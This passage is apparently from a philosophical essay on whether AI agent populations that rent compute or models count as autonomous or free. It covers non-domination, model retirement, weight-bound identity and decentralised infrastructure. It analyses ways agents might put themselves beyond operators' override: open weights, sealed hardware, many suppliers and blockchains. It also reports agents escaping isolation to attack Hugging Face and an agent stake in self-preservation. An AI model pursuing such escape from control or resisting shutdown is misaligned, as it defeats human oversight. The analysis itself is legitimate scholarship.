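Imagine two populations of ten agents that own identical sets of servers, do the same paid work and spend their income on the same repairs. One population, the river agents, gets free electricity from a turbine in a remote river that nobody can reach or divert. The other, the cable agents, gets the same amount free from an operator who could cut it off with a switch. Over five years, neither supply is interrupted.

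Both populations would stop without outside electricity, so the objection that they depend on an outside supply applies equally to both. If the cable agents are less autonomous, the reason must be that someone can switch off their supply at will.

Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure does not support that idea. In both cases, cutting the electricity stops the computing and stopping the repairs eventually makes the servers fail, so the two diagrams are the same. A critic could add an arrow from the operator's goodwill to the cable agents' electricity, but it would be another arrow from outside, and such arrows do not break closure.

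The critic may reply that closure also depends on things that never happen. In the earlier example, a sponsor who would step in if the agents ran short broke the earning loop without paying anything. If a sponsor's unused readiness to help counts, perhaps an operator's unused power to harm should too. But the sponsor changes what would happen if a process inside the loop stopped, because the agents could lose their income and carry on. The switch doesn't change this. If the cable agents stopped earning, their servers would break down just as the river agents' would. Like a drought, the switch is only another way for an outside condition to fail.

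For agents that rent their compute, the host's ability to cut them off even helps to close the loop. Their purchases enable their compute only because the host stops running agents that do not pay; otherwise, they would keep running whether or not they earned anything. The loop does not require the host to be able to cut off agents that have paid.

The switch could still make the cable agents insecure, but how insecure depends on how likely they are to lose power, whatever the cause. Suppose that each year the river has a one in fifty chance of failing and the operator has a one in a thousand chance of pulling the switch. Over five years, the river agents have about a 10% chance of losing power and the cable agents about 0.5%. "Autonomous but insecure" then describes the river agents better, although nobody can switch them off.

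### Living at an operator's discretion

If the operator's discretion matters apart from the risk of withdrawal, the reason has to come from political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out the best-known candidate, Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis".

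The standard example is a well-meaning master who leaves his slaves alone. Anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference must call these slaves fairly free, and must also say that a slave becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit rejects both conclusions because the master could still interfere whenever he liked. Speaking to Persuasion, he cites the Stamp Act, which taxed the American colonists. The British Parliament repealed the act in the 1760s but declared that it had the right to introduce such taxes as it wished. The colonists objected to this declaration even though the tax was gone.

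On Pettit's account, the cable agents are unfree and the river agents are not, even if the operator is more reliable than the river. The river could ruin the agents that rely on it, but they do not depend on anyone's discretion. Pettit's kind of freedom also differs from self-mastery. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was born into slavery, might have governed his own mind perfectly while his master could still sell him. If the cable agents are already autonomous, Pettit's argument supports calling them autonomous but not free.

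Some philosophers, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, object that non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. Pettit replies that a master with an exceptionally kind disposition is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character. Pettit is right that the two ideas differ, because they rank the river agents and the cable agents in opposite orders. But this does not show that domination is worth worrying about when the risk of interference is tiny. The examples of slaves and colonists suggest that it is, but they are persuasive partly because slaves and colonists are people, for whom having a master is an insult as well as a danger.

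### Can anyone dominate a system that has no interests?

*Digital Domination* (2025) describes domination as a stronger party's ability to interfere at its own discretion, without regard for the weaker party's desires or opinions and without having to answer for it. A householder can unplug a refrigerator whenever he likes, but the refrigerator has no desires or opinions. If the cable agents have none either, it makes no sense to call them unfree or to call the river agents free.

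Domination seems to require choices that the stronger party could block or change, so having needs is not enough. Enactivists could distinguish a self-maintaining system from a refrigerator on the grounds that some things are good or bad for the system, but the same is true of a tomato plant, and a gardener who could pull up the plant does not dominate it. AI agents come closer to making such choices than a plant does, since they select jobs, budget and revise plans. Whether the choices are really theirs is a separate question that depends partly on who supplies their reasoning.

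*On the homelessness of artificial intelligence* makes the complaint from the agents' side, comparing an agent on rented compute to a factory worker who owns none of the means of production and whose employer can dismiss her without notice. It argues that to have a home, a mind needs compute that nobody can revoke, the ability to persist, and an identity that others can verify. The complaint would be serious if the agents were minds with something to lose, but the essay bases its comparison on their having memory, inputs and objectives, which a car's navigation system also has.

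Even if the operator dominates the agents, it may not follow that the operator should give up the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on republicanism treats non-domination as one good among several. Parents have a great deal of arbitrary power over their children, and laws on children's rights improved matters by reducing it. Removing that power altogether might destroy family life and the other goods that come with it.

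*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses Pettit's theory to defend the switch. A superintelligent agent would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with people, so people would need to stay able to override it in practice. The paper compares central banks, whose independence works partly because legislators can change their mandate. This argument gets stronger as agents become more capable, and it has little force against ten agents that earn $170 a day. Even if the argument holds, the agents could still be unfree, because an operator could be justified in keeping a power that dominates them.

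### Who sets the terms

Philosophers of human autonomy disagree about whether being in someone's power reduces a person's autonomy or only threatens it. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of theory. On causally relational accounts, relationships and social surroundings help people develop and exercise autonomy. On constitutively relational accounts, a person's social position is part of what her autonomy consists in.

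Many causal accounts are procedural, meaning that a person's autonomy depends on how she reflects on her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a preference for care and dependency can be as autonomous on these accounts as a preference for self-reliance. Two people who reflect equally well would therefore be equally autonomous, even if one lives at another's mercy. Oshana (2006) disagrees, arguing that autonomy requires the absence of certain social relations as well as command over one's own motives. If her view applies to agent populations at all, it supports the strongest conclusion, that the cable agents do not govern themselves.

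Garnett (2014), in *The Autonomous Life*, takes a similar position, defining autonomy as resistance to being subjected to other people's wills. On this definition, someone who is easy to manipulate but by luck never meets a manipulator is not autonomous. The cable agents may likewise just have been lucky in their operator.

However, Garnett's definition concerns getting someone to do something, and a switch only makes the agents stop. The operator can use it to direct them only if he threatens to use it or they change their behaviour to avoid provoking him. Garnett gives the example of a husband who flies into violent rages when his desires go unmet but hardly thinks about his wife. He gives no orders, yet her only reasonable choice is to give him what he wants. Similarly, the cable agents might turn down work that competes with the operator's business, although nobody has told them to. They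 would then be acting differently from the river agents, and the critic could bring the control charge as well as the revocation charge.

Threats of this kind work only on agents that act to keep themselves running. An agent that followed OpenClaw's original ban on pursuing self-preservation would have little reason to give in to a threat of shutdown. By removing that ban, the OpenLife researchers may have given anyone who controls the agents' budget more leverage over them. But agents subject to this leverage could still be autonomous on Garnett's account, which requires enough resistance, not complete immunity.

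Research on assistive technology makes the difference between receiving help and being under someone's authority more concrete. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives and found that researchers often equated autonomy with doing things unaided. For example, one smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred help.

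Jang and colleagues ask whether a person acts alone or with others, and whether she has recognised authority over the terms. They use "dependence" only for lacking power over the terms, whether or not anyone is helping. For example, people who stutter helped to design video-call features that signal "I'm not done" and stop fluent speakers from jumping back in. Speakers who use these features rely on the rest of the group, but on their own terms. Families who wait months for an insurer to approve a child's device rely on others on the insurer's terms. A person can also be alone on someone else's terms, like users of social virtual reality who do not speak and have to cope with platforms built around voice.

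By this standard, agents that pay a host are dependent because the host writes the contract, not merely because they rent. They would be less dependent if they could negotiate the contract, or refuse it and use another host. But Jang and colleagues judge the terms by what disabled people themselves want. If a developer chose the agents' aims, better terms would mainly serve the developer's wishes.

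The terms on which someone controls a supply can matter a great deal. Doctors are physically able to switch off a patient's ventilator at any moment, but in most legal systems they may not do so while she is competent and wants to live, and in many they must do so if she asks. Their position is like Bob's in an example of Pettit's. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does not dominate her, because he has this power on her instructions and answers to her for it.

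Now suppose a new law lets doctors stop treatment on a whim. The patient breathes and reasons as she did before, but she now lives at her doctors' mercy. Her case repeats the contrast between the river and the cable, except that she plainly has interests, and the change plainly matters. Still, it would be odd to say that the law took away her ability to run her own affairs. Enactivists in particular have reason not to say so, because Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) argue in *Locked-in syndrome* that the forms of agency enactivists care about survive bodily paralysis. "Autonomous but not free" describes her better than "not autonomous", unless one accepts a view like Oshana's.

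### A company that a court can dissolve

Because the agents form a group, a company may be a closer comparison than a patient. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent if its procedures give it reasonably consistent beliefs and goals and it acts on them.

Majority voting does not guarantee this consistency. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is rising and the company can afford it. Ann believes both, Ben believes only that demand is rising, and Cath believes only that the company can afford it. A majority accepts each condition, but only Ann votes to build. To be consistent, the company needs another rule, such as voting on the conditions and accepting whatever follows. That rule may commit it to a factory that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit therefore think that a group's attitudes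 can differ from those of its members.

A court can wind up a company, but until it does, the company can still make plans, sign contracts and keep to its decisions. A group can meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency even if someone has the power to dissolve it. A population of agents with a way of settling disagreements between its members could therefore meet them too, even if an operator could switch it off.

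The company does have a protection that the agents lack. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. By this standard, a company that only a court can dissolve, on stated grounds and after a hearing, is much better off than one that a minister can close on a whim. Both companies are equally capable of agency, so the rules affect their freedom and security but not whether they are agents.

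List and Pettit hold that a group's rights should depend on the interests of the individuals it affects, and they do not think that companies deserve the same standing as people. If they are right, an operator who shuts down a population might wrong its customers or its owner without wronging the population.

### Autonomy and immunity to override

Writers on blockchain agents draw a similar distinction for practical reasons. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) ask who holds "override power", the ability to intervene decisively when a system must stop or change. They define autonomy as operating without continuous human direction, the loose sense common in the technology industry, and call an agent "sovereign" to the extent that no single party can end its operation.

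An agent can have either property without the other. An agent on an ordinary cloud service may act independently even though the cloud company can shut it down, while a rigid, rule-following program with almost no autonomy may run on infrastructure that nobody can easily stop. Hu and Rong add that sovereignty belongs to an agent's position rather than to the agent itself, because the same code can have it on one system and lack it on another, which is how the river agents and the cable agents differ.

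Override power can also cover only some of what an agent does. In an experiment called Freysa, an agent guarded a prize fund that people could win only by persuading it to pay out. Nobody could overrule its decisions, but they concerned only the fund. Another agent, Truth Terminal, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, but it reached its audience through an account that the social network X could suspend.

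Hu and Rong's main example of sovereignty is less convincing. They place Spore.fun near the top of their scale because, they say, even its developers could not terminate the agents. But their own 2025 study of Spore.fun described a switch that let the developers shut down any agent. They also point out that agents nobody can directly override still need token markets for money and outside providers for compute, which gives other people leverage.

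*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It defines intelligence autonomy as acting on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following prewritten rules, and execution autonomy as resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but those on ordinary servers lack execution autonomy because an administrator can turn the servers off. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval, which the paper calls automation, but it adds neither kind of autonomy.

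Part of the dispute over revocable agents is about what "autonomy" means. Allen and colleagues count immunity to shutdown as a kind of autonomy, whereas Hu and Rong distinguish it from autonomy. Both would describe an agent on a cloud server as acting largely by itself and being easy to turn off. Neither distinction covers self-maintenance. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, may be almost impossible to stop, but it keeps working because people run and repair thousands of computers.

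### How much discretion operators have

The standard objection assumes that operators can stop "at will", but most real operators have less freedom than that. Stopping may cost them money, for example. *Digital Domination* quotes Pettit as saying that freedom requires there to be no doorkeeper who can close a door "more or less without cost". The large host in the earlier example is close to being such a doorkeeper, since it would hardly notice losing the ten agents. The agents have some power over the small host because it could not stay open without them, though a technician who was angry or tired enough could still shut it down.

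A contract can do more. If the large host had to give 30 days' notice, the agents could use the time to set up copies elsewhere, and a decision that would have ended them would only force them to move. This would make them much more secure, but whether it would make them freer depends on who can enforce the contract. As Hu and Rong note, the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person that can hold rights and obligations. The contract is therefore with whoever opened the account, and that person could waive the notice or close the account. The agents would depend less on the host's discretion, but no less on the account holder's.

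Garnett counts legally protected status among the traits that make people hard to subject to another's will. The agents lack this status. Their protection under the contract is more like that of a historic building whose owner may not demolish it, since that rule exists for the benefit of people who value the building.

Operators who are able to stop a system may also fail to do so because they do not know what it is doing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

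Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for systems that act on their own, and mostly the legal authority for economic and informational harms. These were harmful systems that people had a reason to stop, so the figures are weak evidence of how often operators cut off agents that behave well and pay their bills. But they suggest that the power to stop a system is often weaker in practice than the objection implies.

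The law can also prevent operators from giving up the power to shut a system down. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. An operator covered by this rule could not promise an AI population that nobody would ever switch it off. Such requirements are still uncommon. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements in only seven.

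A government can also order an operator to stop when the operator would rather continue. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

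Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This standard is close to the procedural test for arbitrary power, and the directive did badly on it because the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic could switch off its customers' agents, but it was itself subject to the government's discretion. A population of agents that ran only on Fable 5 would have stopped for almost three weeks, however much money it had and however much Anthropic wanted to keep it as a customer.

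## What changes when the rented resource is the agents' own reasoning?

A company that supplies the agents' model can change how they think. Feeding an organism does not by itself give anyone that power over it. A bacterium gets its energy from sugar, but its own proteins determine whether it swims on or turns. A hosted model runs on a company's own machines, and the company charges for its use. An agent that calls such a model gets its decisions from outside, too. Its software sends the model a description of the situation, and the reply determines what the agent does next.

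If Anthropic had answered requests for Fable 5 with a different model in June 2026 instead of withdrawing Fable 5, agents that relied on it would have kept working with the same wallets and files, but they might have made different decisions.

### Disturbing the agents and changing how they respond

Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example spend their $150 a day on calls to a hosted model. If the price rises by 20%, their daily bill rises to $180, which is $10 more than they earn, so their $600 reserve will last 60 days. They might make fewer calls, move routine jobs to a cheaper model or charge their customers more. An outage would cost them up to $170 a day in lost income, and afterwards they could sign up with a second provider. In both cases the provider changes the agents' circumstances, and the agents decide how to respond.

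Suppose the price stays the same but the company replaces the model. The old model turned down jobs it was unlikely to finish, and the new one accepts nearly everything. The agents have the same files and receive the same offers, but they take on work they would have refused a day earlier. Rewriting their instructions can have a similar effect, as it may have done in OpenLife.

In enactivist terms, the price rise is a perturbation, because its effect depends on how the agents are organised. Replacing the model changes that organisation, and therefore how the agents respond to the next price rise.

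Di Paolo and Thompson's diagrams do not show this difference. If the company withdraws the model, the agents' work stops, so the relation between model and work is enabling. If the company replaces the model, the work changes but continues. That is only a contextual effect, which the diagrams leave out. The replacement therefore does not change the diagram, and the earning loop is as closed as before. To find out whether someone else is directing the agents, an enactivist has to ask where their actions and norms come from.

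An outside change in how a system responds is not always heteronomy, since a stroke can change a person's judgement without putting anyone else in charge. A clearer case of heteronomy is the fungus that infects carpenter ants. It makes an ant climb a plant and bite into it in a spot that suits the fungus. Until the fungus kills it, the ant still digests food and maintains its tissues, but it no longer governs where it goes. So this kind of control counts against self-government more than against self-maintenance.

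A routine model upgrade is more like the stroke, since the company is not trying to make these ten agents do anything. But the company can change the model again, and it chooses what each change does. A call to a hosted model also fits Varela's control description almost perfectly, because the model turns input text into output text by a rule the company has chosen, much as the bank chose the rule for Thompson's cash machine. An enactivist should therefore call the agents' reasoning heteronomous even when nobody is changing the model. Whether the whole population is heteronomous depends on what else it does, such as keeping its own records and choosing between providers.

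Instructions give weaker control over agents that can edit them. An OpenLife agent could delete a line the researchers had added to its self-description, but not an instruction a model provider added on the provider's own servers.

### Retirement and replacement in 2025 and 2026

Providers retire models often, and they differ in how they handle requests to retired models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, such requests fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Sonnet 4.6, which runs two of the OpenLife agents, is safe from retirement only until 17 February 2027.

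OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models and at least three months for specialised versions, but as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

Google sometimes redirects requests instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In March it had also redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eleven days after announcing that model's shutdown. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and by 1 December Google had announced automatic routing for that model too, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

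When an operator retires a model, requests to it can either fail or be redirected to a replacement. Redirection is more convenient for most customers because their software keeps working, but it changes the agents' reasoning, while failure interrupts their service. For a population that is supposed to govern itself, it is better for requests to fail after advance notice. The agents can then use the old model to test several possible successors before it is withdrawn, so their existing judgement has some part in choosing what replaces it. After an automatic switch, they would already be reasoning with the new model when they assessed it.

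When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can refuse such upgrades, but then their deployment stops working on the retirement date, which Microsoft will not extend. Until that date, normally 18 months after launch, Microsoft promises not to alter a generally available model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A hosted model can therefore be quite stable for a while, but the agents cannot keep it permanently.

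The effects of replacing a model can be hard to notice. A new model may hedge more, leave out data fields or use its tools in a different order without anything crashing, according to a summary of Microsoft's guidance (news.baeke.info, 2026). An agent that monitored only its error rate would miss these changes.

Providers also make changes aimed at particular kinds of request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that another safeguard at first secretly altered Fable 5's answers when Anthropic suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly pass such requests to Opus 4.8.

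This is closer to control than a general upgrade is, because the company decides which requests get a different answer and why. The safeguard is also meant to prevent anyone from training their own model on Fable 5's answers, which is one way a population of agents might become more independent.

Anthropic has taken some steps to soften the retirement of its models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of public models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it, but does not commit to acting on the preferences the model expresses. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 remains available to paying users after its retirement in January 2026, but does not promise the same for other models. These commitments cover models and their users, not the agents that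 run on the models. Nobody has to consult an agent before retiring the model it reasons with, even if the agent has two years of records and customers.

### Three ways to run a model

A population can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can stop supporting the model but cannot take back the copies. One of the OpenLife agents already runs on an open-weight model, though on the researchers' machine.

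If the population runs the model on rented hardware, the power to change the model passes to the host, which can also edit the agents' files, add instructions, copy the agents or load different weights under the same name. The agents could compare the stored weights with the published ones, but the host also controls the program that makes the comparison, so it could falsify the result.

A trusted execution environment gives some protection, because it is a sealed part of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, cites an agent called tee_hee_he whose account and wallet keys were sealed so that even its developers could not use them during the run. But the agents then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Suzuki lists attacks on the sealed hardware as a remaining weakness. The host can still turn the machine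 off.

In the third arrangement, the population pays for the upkeep of the hardware it runs on, as with the small host described earlier. The technician has physical access to the servers, so she could replace the model as easily as a large company could. Unlike the company, she depends on the agents' money, and if the agents can hire somebody else, they have some say over who holds this power.

| Arrangement | Who can replace the model? | What else can the operator change? | What can the agents decide? |
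|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model hosted by a company | The company | Prices, safeguards, available settings and hidden instructions | Which provider to use and what to write in their files |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | The agents or the host | Anything on the machine that sealed hardware does not protect | Also which model to run and whether to retrain it |
| Open-weight model on hardware the agents pay to maintain | The agents or whoever has access to the machine | The same, through the technician | Also which repairs to buy and perhaps whom to hire |

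Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast that a population of agents still using a 2025 model would probably lose customers to competitors with newer ones, and might have to upgrade to survive. But as with a price rise, the agents can decide when to switch and what to switch to.

No arrangement removes the influence of the developer who trained the model. Even a downloaded model keeps the tendencies it had when it was released. The agents could retrain an open-weight model, but those tendencies would shape how they chose to do it.

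### A network tied to a key

Suzuki built a small agent whose operator cannot secretly replace its neural network. The network has 416 weights, and a private key, the kind of secret number that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, determines all of them:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here W is the set of weights, sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that expands a short secret into a long string of random-looking numbers. A given key always produces the same weights, and in practice no other key produces them.

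At registration, the agent's host posts a fingerprint of the weights to a test version of the Solana blockchain. It also posts a proof that the weights and the agent's public key come from the same secret, without revealing that secret. At every later step, the host must prove that the neural network ran with weights matching the fingerprint and started from the state in which the previous step ended. It must also sign the new state with the agent's private key. The blockchain rejects any step that fails these checks.

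The signature alone would keep out anyone without the key. The operator has the key, so the check on the weights is there to stop the operator from running a different network under the same identity. When Suzuki submitted a step with substituted weights, the blockchain rejected it, but customers of a hosted model have no comparable protection.

In the main test, the agent completed 166 cycles in 2.36 days, roughly one every 20 minutes. The host's software restarted twice, once after a network outage, and resumed from the recorded state each time. The blockchain rejected none of the steps. In a separate test, each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

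The design would be hard to apply to the agents in this debate. It generates random weights from a key and never trains them, but a language model's weights have to come from training. An engineer could register a fingerprint of a trained model instead, but would still have to prove each run. Suzuki expects the resources needed for a proof to grow roughly in line with the amount of computation, and language models have billions of weights.

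Suzuki also says that the operator can still halt the agent by not submitting its next step, or seize it by copying the key. In the basic version, the operator also chooses the network's inputs. A later version requires inputs to be signed with a designated key, but the operator held that key too in the reported runs. An operator who cannot alter the network can therefore still steer it by choosing its inputs.

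The later version also charges the agent for each cycle and stops it if its balance falls too low. Over 168 cycles the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, with the cut-off at 10 million. The agent earned nothing, and the test coins had no value. Suzuki does not think this rule gives the agent norms of its own. He says that would require the agent to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm.

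### Does earning answer the case against language models?

Barandiaran and Almendros begin their case against language models being agents by arguing that it is hard to say which system the agent would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware underneath. None of these produces or sustains itself. Unlike a cell's membrane, the hardware doesn't depend on the activity it supports, and it stays intact when it runs nothing.

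Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model is neither produced by its own activity nor directly affected by it. The second objection would not apply to ten agents that pay for their compute with what they earn, because bad work would lose them customers and eventually their compute. The first would still apply, since the agents would not have produced the model or the servers.

Suzuki proposes that the identity of an agent built on a language model lies in a signed record of its prompts and memories. That record could stay continuous even if a different model did the reasoning every cycle. This fits the OpenLife agents, whose files carry over from one waking to the next.

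This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to call the population autonomous. If the model is part of the population, an outside company makes and replaces the population's most important part. If the model is outside, the population consists mainly of records, money and accounts, and something else does its thinking. It would then keep its identity when the model is replaced, but it would have little ability to act. A defender could reply that an animal's nervous system would also do little without the rest of its body, but the animal grows and maintains both, whereas the population relies on a company for its model.

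On norms, Barandiaran and Almendros object that engineers set the measure of error and that a language model's existence is not precarious. They point out that models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but do not notice them unprompted. A population of agents can supply its own prompts, for example by having one agent check another's work. This improves the work, but it does not show whose standard the checker applies.

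Earning does add a standard that no engineer wrote into the model. The population has to cover its costs or stop, whatever its instructions are. But a rock on a cliff also stays there only under certain conditions. Enactivists require a system to regulate itself by its norms, and the agents respond to a falling balance because of a model that somebody else trained and instructions that somebody else may have written. If the provider replaced the model with one that ignored money, the agents would stop following the standard even though it still applied to them.

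Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas engineers keep software as separate as possible from the hardware it runs on. He concludes that a language model will never set its own goals.

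The point about separation is a good one. Separation lets the agents move to another host in a day, and it also lets a provider replace their reasoning without disturbing anything else. But Jaeger's conclusion is too strong. He shows that the system's original objective came from outside, but not that everything it later pursues does too. Organisms did not choose the tendencies they inherited either. His better argument is that organisms make and maintain the bodies that have those tendencies, while an earning population does not make or maintain its model.

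Barandiaran and Almendros allow that norms can also arise from behaviour. In their account, a person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, with goals that go beyond staying alive. An agent's habits might do something similar if they changed the agent itself, but at present they mostly change its files. An agent that has learned to check its balance before accepting a job keeps this habit after a model replacement only if it wrote the rule down and the new model follows it.

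Their third condition concerns the source of a system's actions, and they illustrate it with a hospital patient. A nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but the patient is not the one acting. Similarly, if a provider installed a better model and the ten agents' income rose from $170 to $200 a day, the population would be more secure, but it would not have brought about the improvement itself. The population would have a better claim to the improvement if it had compared several models and chosen that one.

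The population's claim would be stronger still if it retrained its own model on the results of its work, keeping whatever helped it to earn. Its activity would then shape its later reasoning, and its need to stay solvent would partly determine what counted as an error. Retraining hosted models is becoming harder. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service retraining platform on 6 January 2027, and it retires customers' retrained versions along with the original model. Nobody could retire a retrained open-weight model, but the agents might learn to do whatever brings in money, including sending false invoices like those in Bottleneck Labs' trial. If a developer had set up the retraining and chosen income as the target, Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that the norm came from outside.

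## Could many suppliers, or automated industry, end the dependence?

Having many suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to stop an agent population, but people would still have to make and run the machines. Automated industry could remove that need, although forecasters disagree by decades about when it might arrive.

### Power over a customer

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power exists only between particular parties, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. One party depends on another more if it badly wants what the other can provide, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A:

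P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P is how much resistance A could overcome if it demanded something B disliked, and D is B's dependence. The equation also holds with A and B swapped, so each can have power over the other.

Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example rent everything from the large host and have no alternative. They pay $150 a day and earn $170, and the host would lose little if they left. It could raise their bill to almost $170, and they would still do better to pay than to stop operating. If a second host offers the same service for $155, the first can add only about $5 before the agents have a reason to leave. Emerson also counts the cost of using an alternative, so the first host could charge more if moving were expensive. The second host reduces the first host's power over the agents, even though they need as much compute as before.

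Suppose ten agents each run on a different host, and each host has a 1% chance of cutting off its agent in a given month. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that at least one agent loses its host is about 10%, but the chance that all ten do is only one in a hundred billion billion. Real hosts are not that independent. They might all rely on the same model provider, and even a one in a thousand chance that the provider withdraws its service would be far greater than the chance that all ten hosts independently cut off their agents. A second model provider would then add much more security than an eleventh host, which would add almost none.

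In Emerson's account, finding more suppliers spreads dependence over new relationships. He cites Hopi families, in which a child depends on many "mothers" instead of one. Each adult has less power over the child as a result, but the child still needs someone's care.

The small host, which takes in $200 a day and spends $180, needs its customers more. If the agents could easily move, they could demand a discount of up to $20 a day, because the host would still break even at $20 off but would have to close if they left. If they could not move, both sides would be in a weak position. Emerson argues that two parties that badly need each other can each have a lot of power over the other, so equal power does not cancel out.

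The agents could also weaken the large host's power by needing less compute, for instance by running a smaller model. Or they could join other populations to bargain with the host, as workers do in a union. If a thousand such populations threatened to leave together, the host would have to take the threat seriously.

Emerson distinguishes such changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. Agents that edit their own instructions could do this easily by deleting any aim their host disliked. They would get on better with the host, but it would have just as much power over them.

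### Infrastructure without a single switch

Some developers want infrastructure on which no supplier has override power. Hu and Rong describe it as a stack of six layers, from the bottom up:

- **Physical equipment:** cables, wireless links and data centres.
- **Internet protocols:** shared rules for sending data, which can take another route if one fails.
- **Blockchains:** records and programs that many independent computers check and run.
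- **Decentralised hardware networks:** markets in which many separate owners rent out their machines, usually for tokens.
- **Trusted execution environments:** the sealed parts of processors described earlier.
- **The agent:** its model, memory and private keys.

Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how well such systems resist collapse or intervention by any one party. Hardness increases when more independent parties run the system, when only the agent controls its keys and money, when no single party can change the code, and when the agent can afford to replace a supplier.

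In their account, every layer gives an agent some protection, but the agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The vulnerability seems more important because an agent needs all the layers at once. A blockchain that nobody can stop is little help if one company supplies the agent's model. According to CryptoRank, Vitalik Buterin raised this problem about the agent whose developer had said that it earned its existence, pointing out that the supposedly sovereign agent ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bankless describes Conway Cloud, a service meant to rent servers and model calls to agents without human registration. If it works at scale, it will make compute easier to buy, but somebody will still have to own and repair the servers.

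Even a population with no weak layer would rely on many people. Workers would have to make its chips and keep the power stations running, and customers would have to keep paying. People maintain blockchains largely for the rewards, and many would switch off their computers if the rewards no longer covered the electricity. No one person could stop the population, but it would stop if enough people lost interest. Spreading the work over thousands of small owners might even increase the number of people it needs.

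Hard infrastructure is therefore a much better answer to the revocation charge than to the supply charge. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes the cost of computation as the only limit on self-copying that is intrinsic to AI. A smart contract can sit unused for years at no cost, but an agent must pay for computation every day it keeps thinking.

### How Ethereum's users reversed a theft

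People can sometimes jointly override a system that none of them can override alone. The best-known case began in June 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate account. For several weeks, the fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing the money.

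Ethereum's developers used the time to write a version of the network's software that would move the money to a contract where the investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority objected that nobody should undo what a program had done according to its code. They kept the old version running as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's transfer stood. This kind of split is called a hard fork.

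A majority could use the same method to empty an agent population's wallets. The agents might keep their money on the minority's blockchain, but it would be worth much less if most customers and traders used the majority's. So a population that no single party can shut down may still depend on the consent of a large group.

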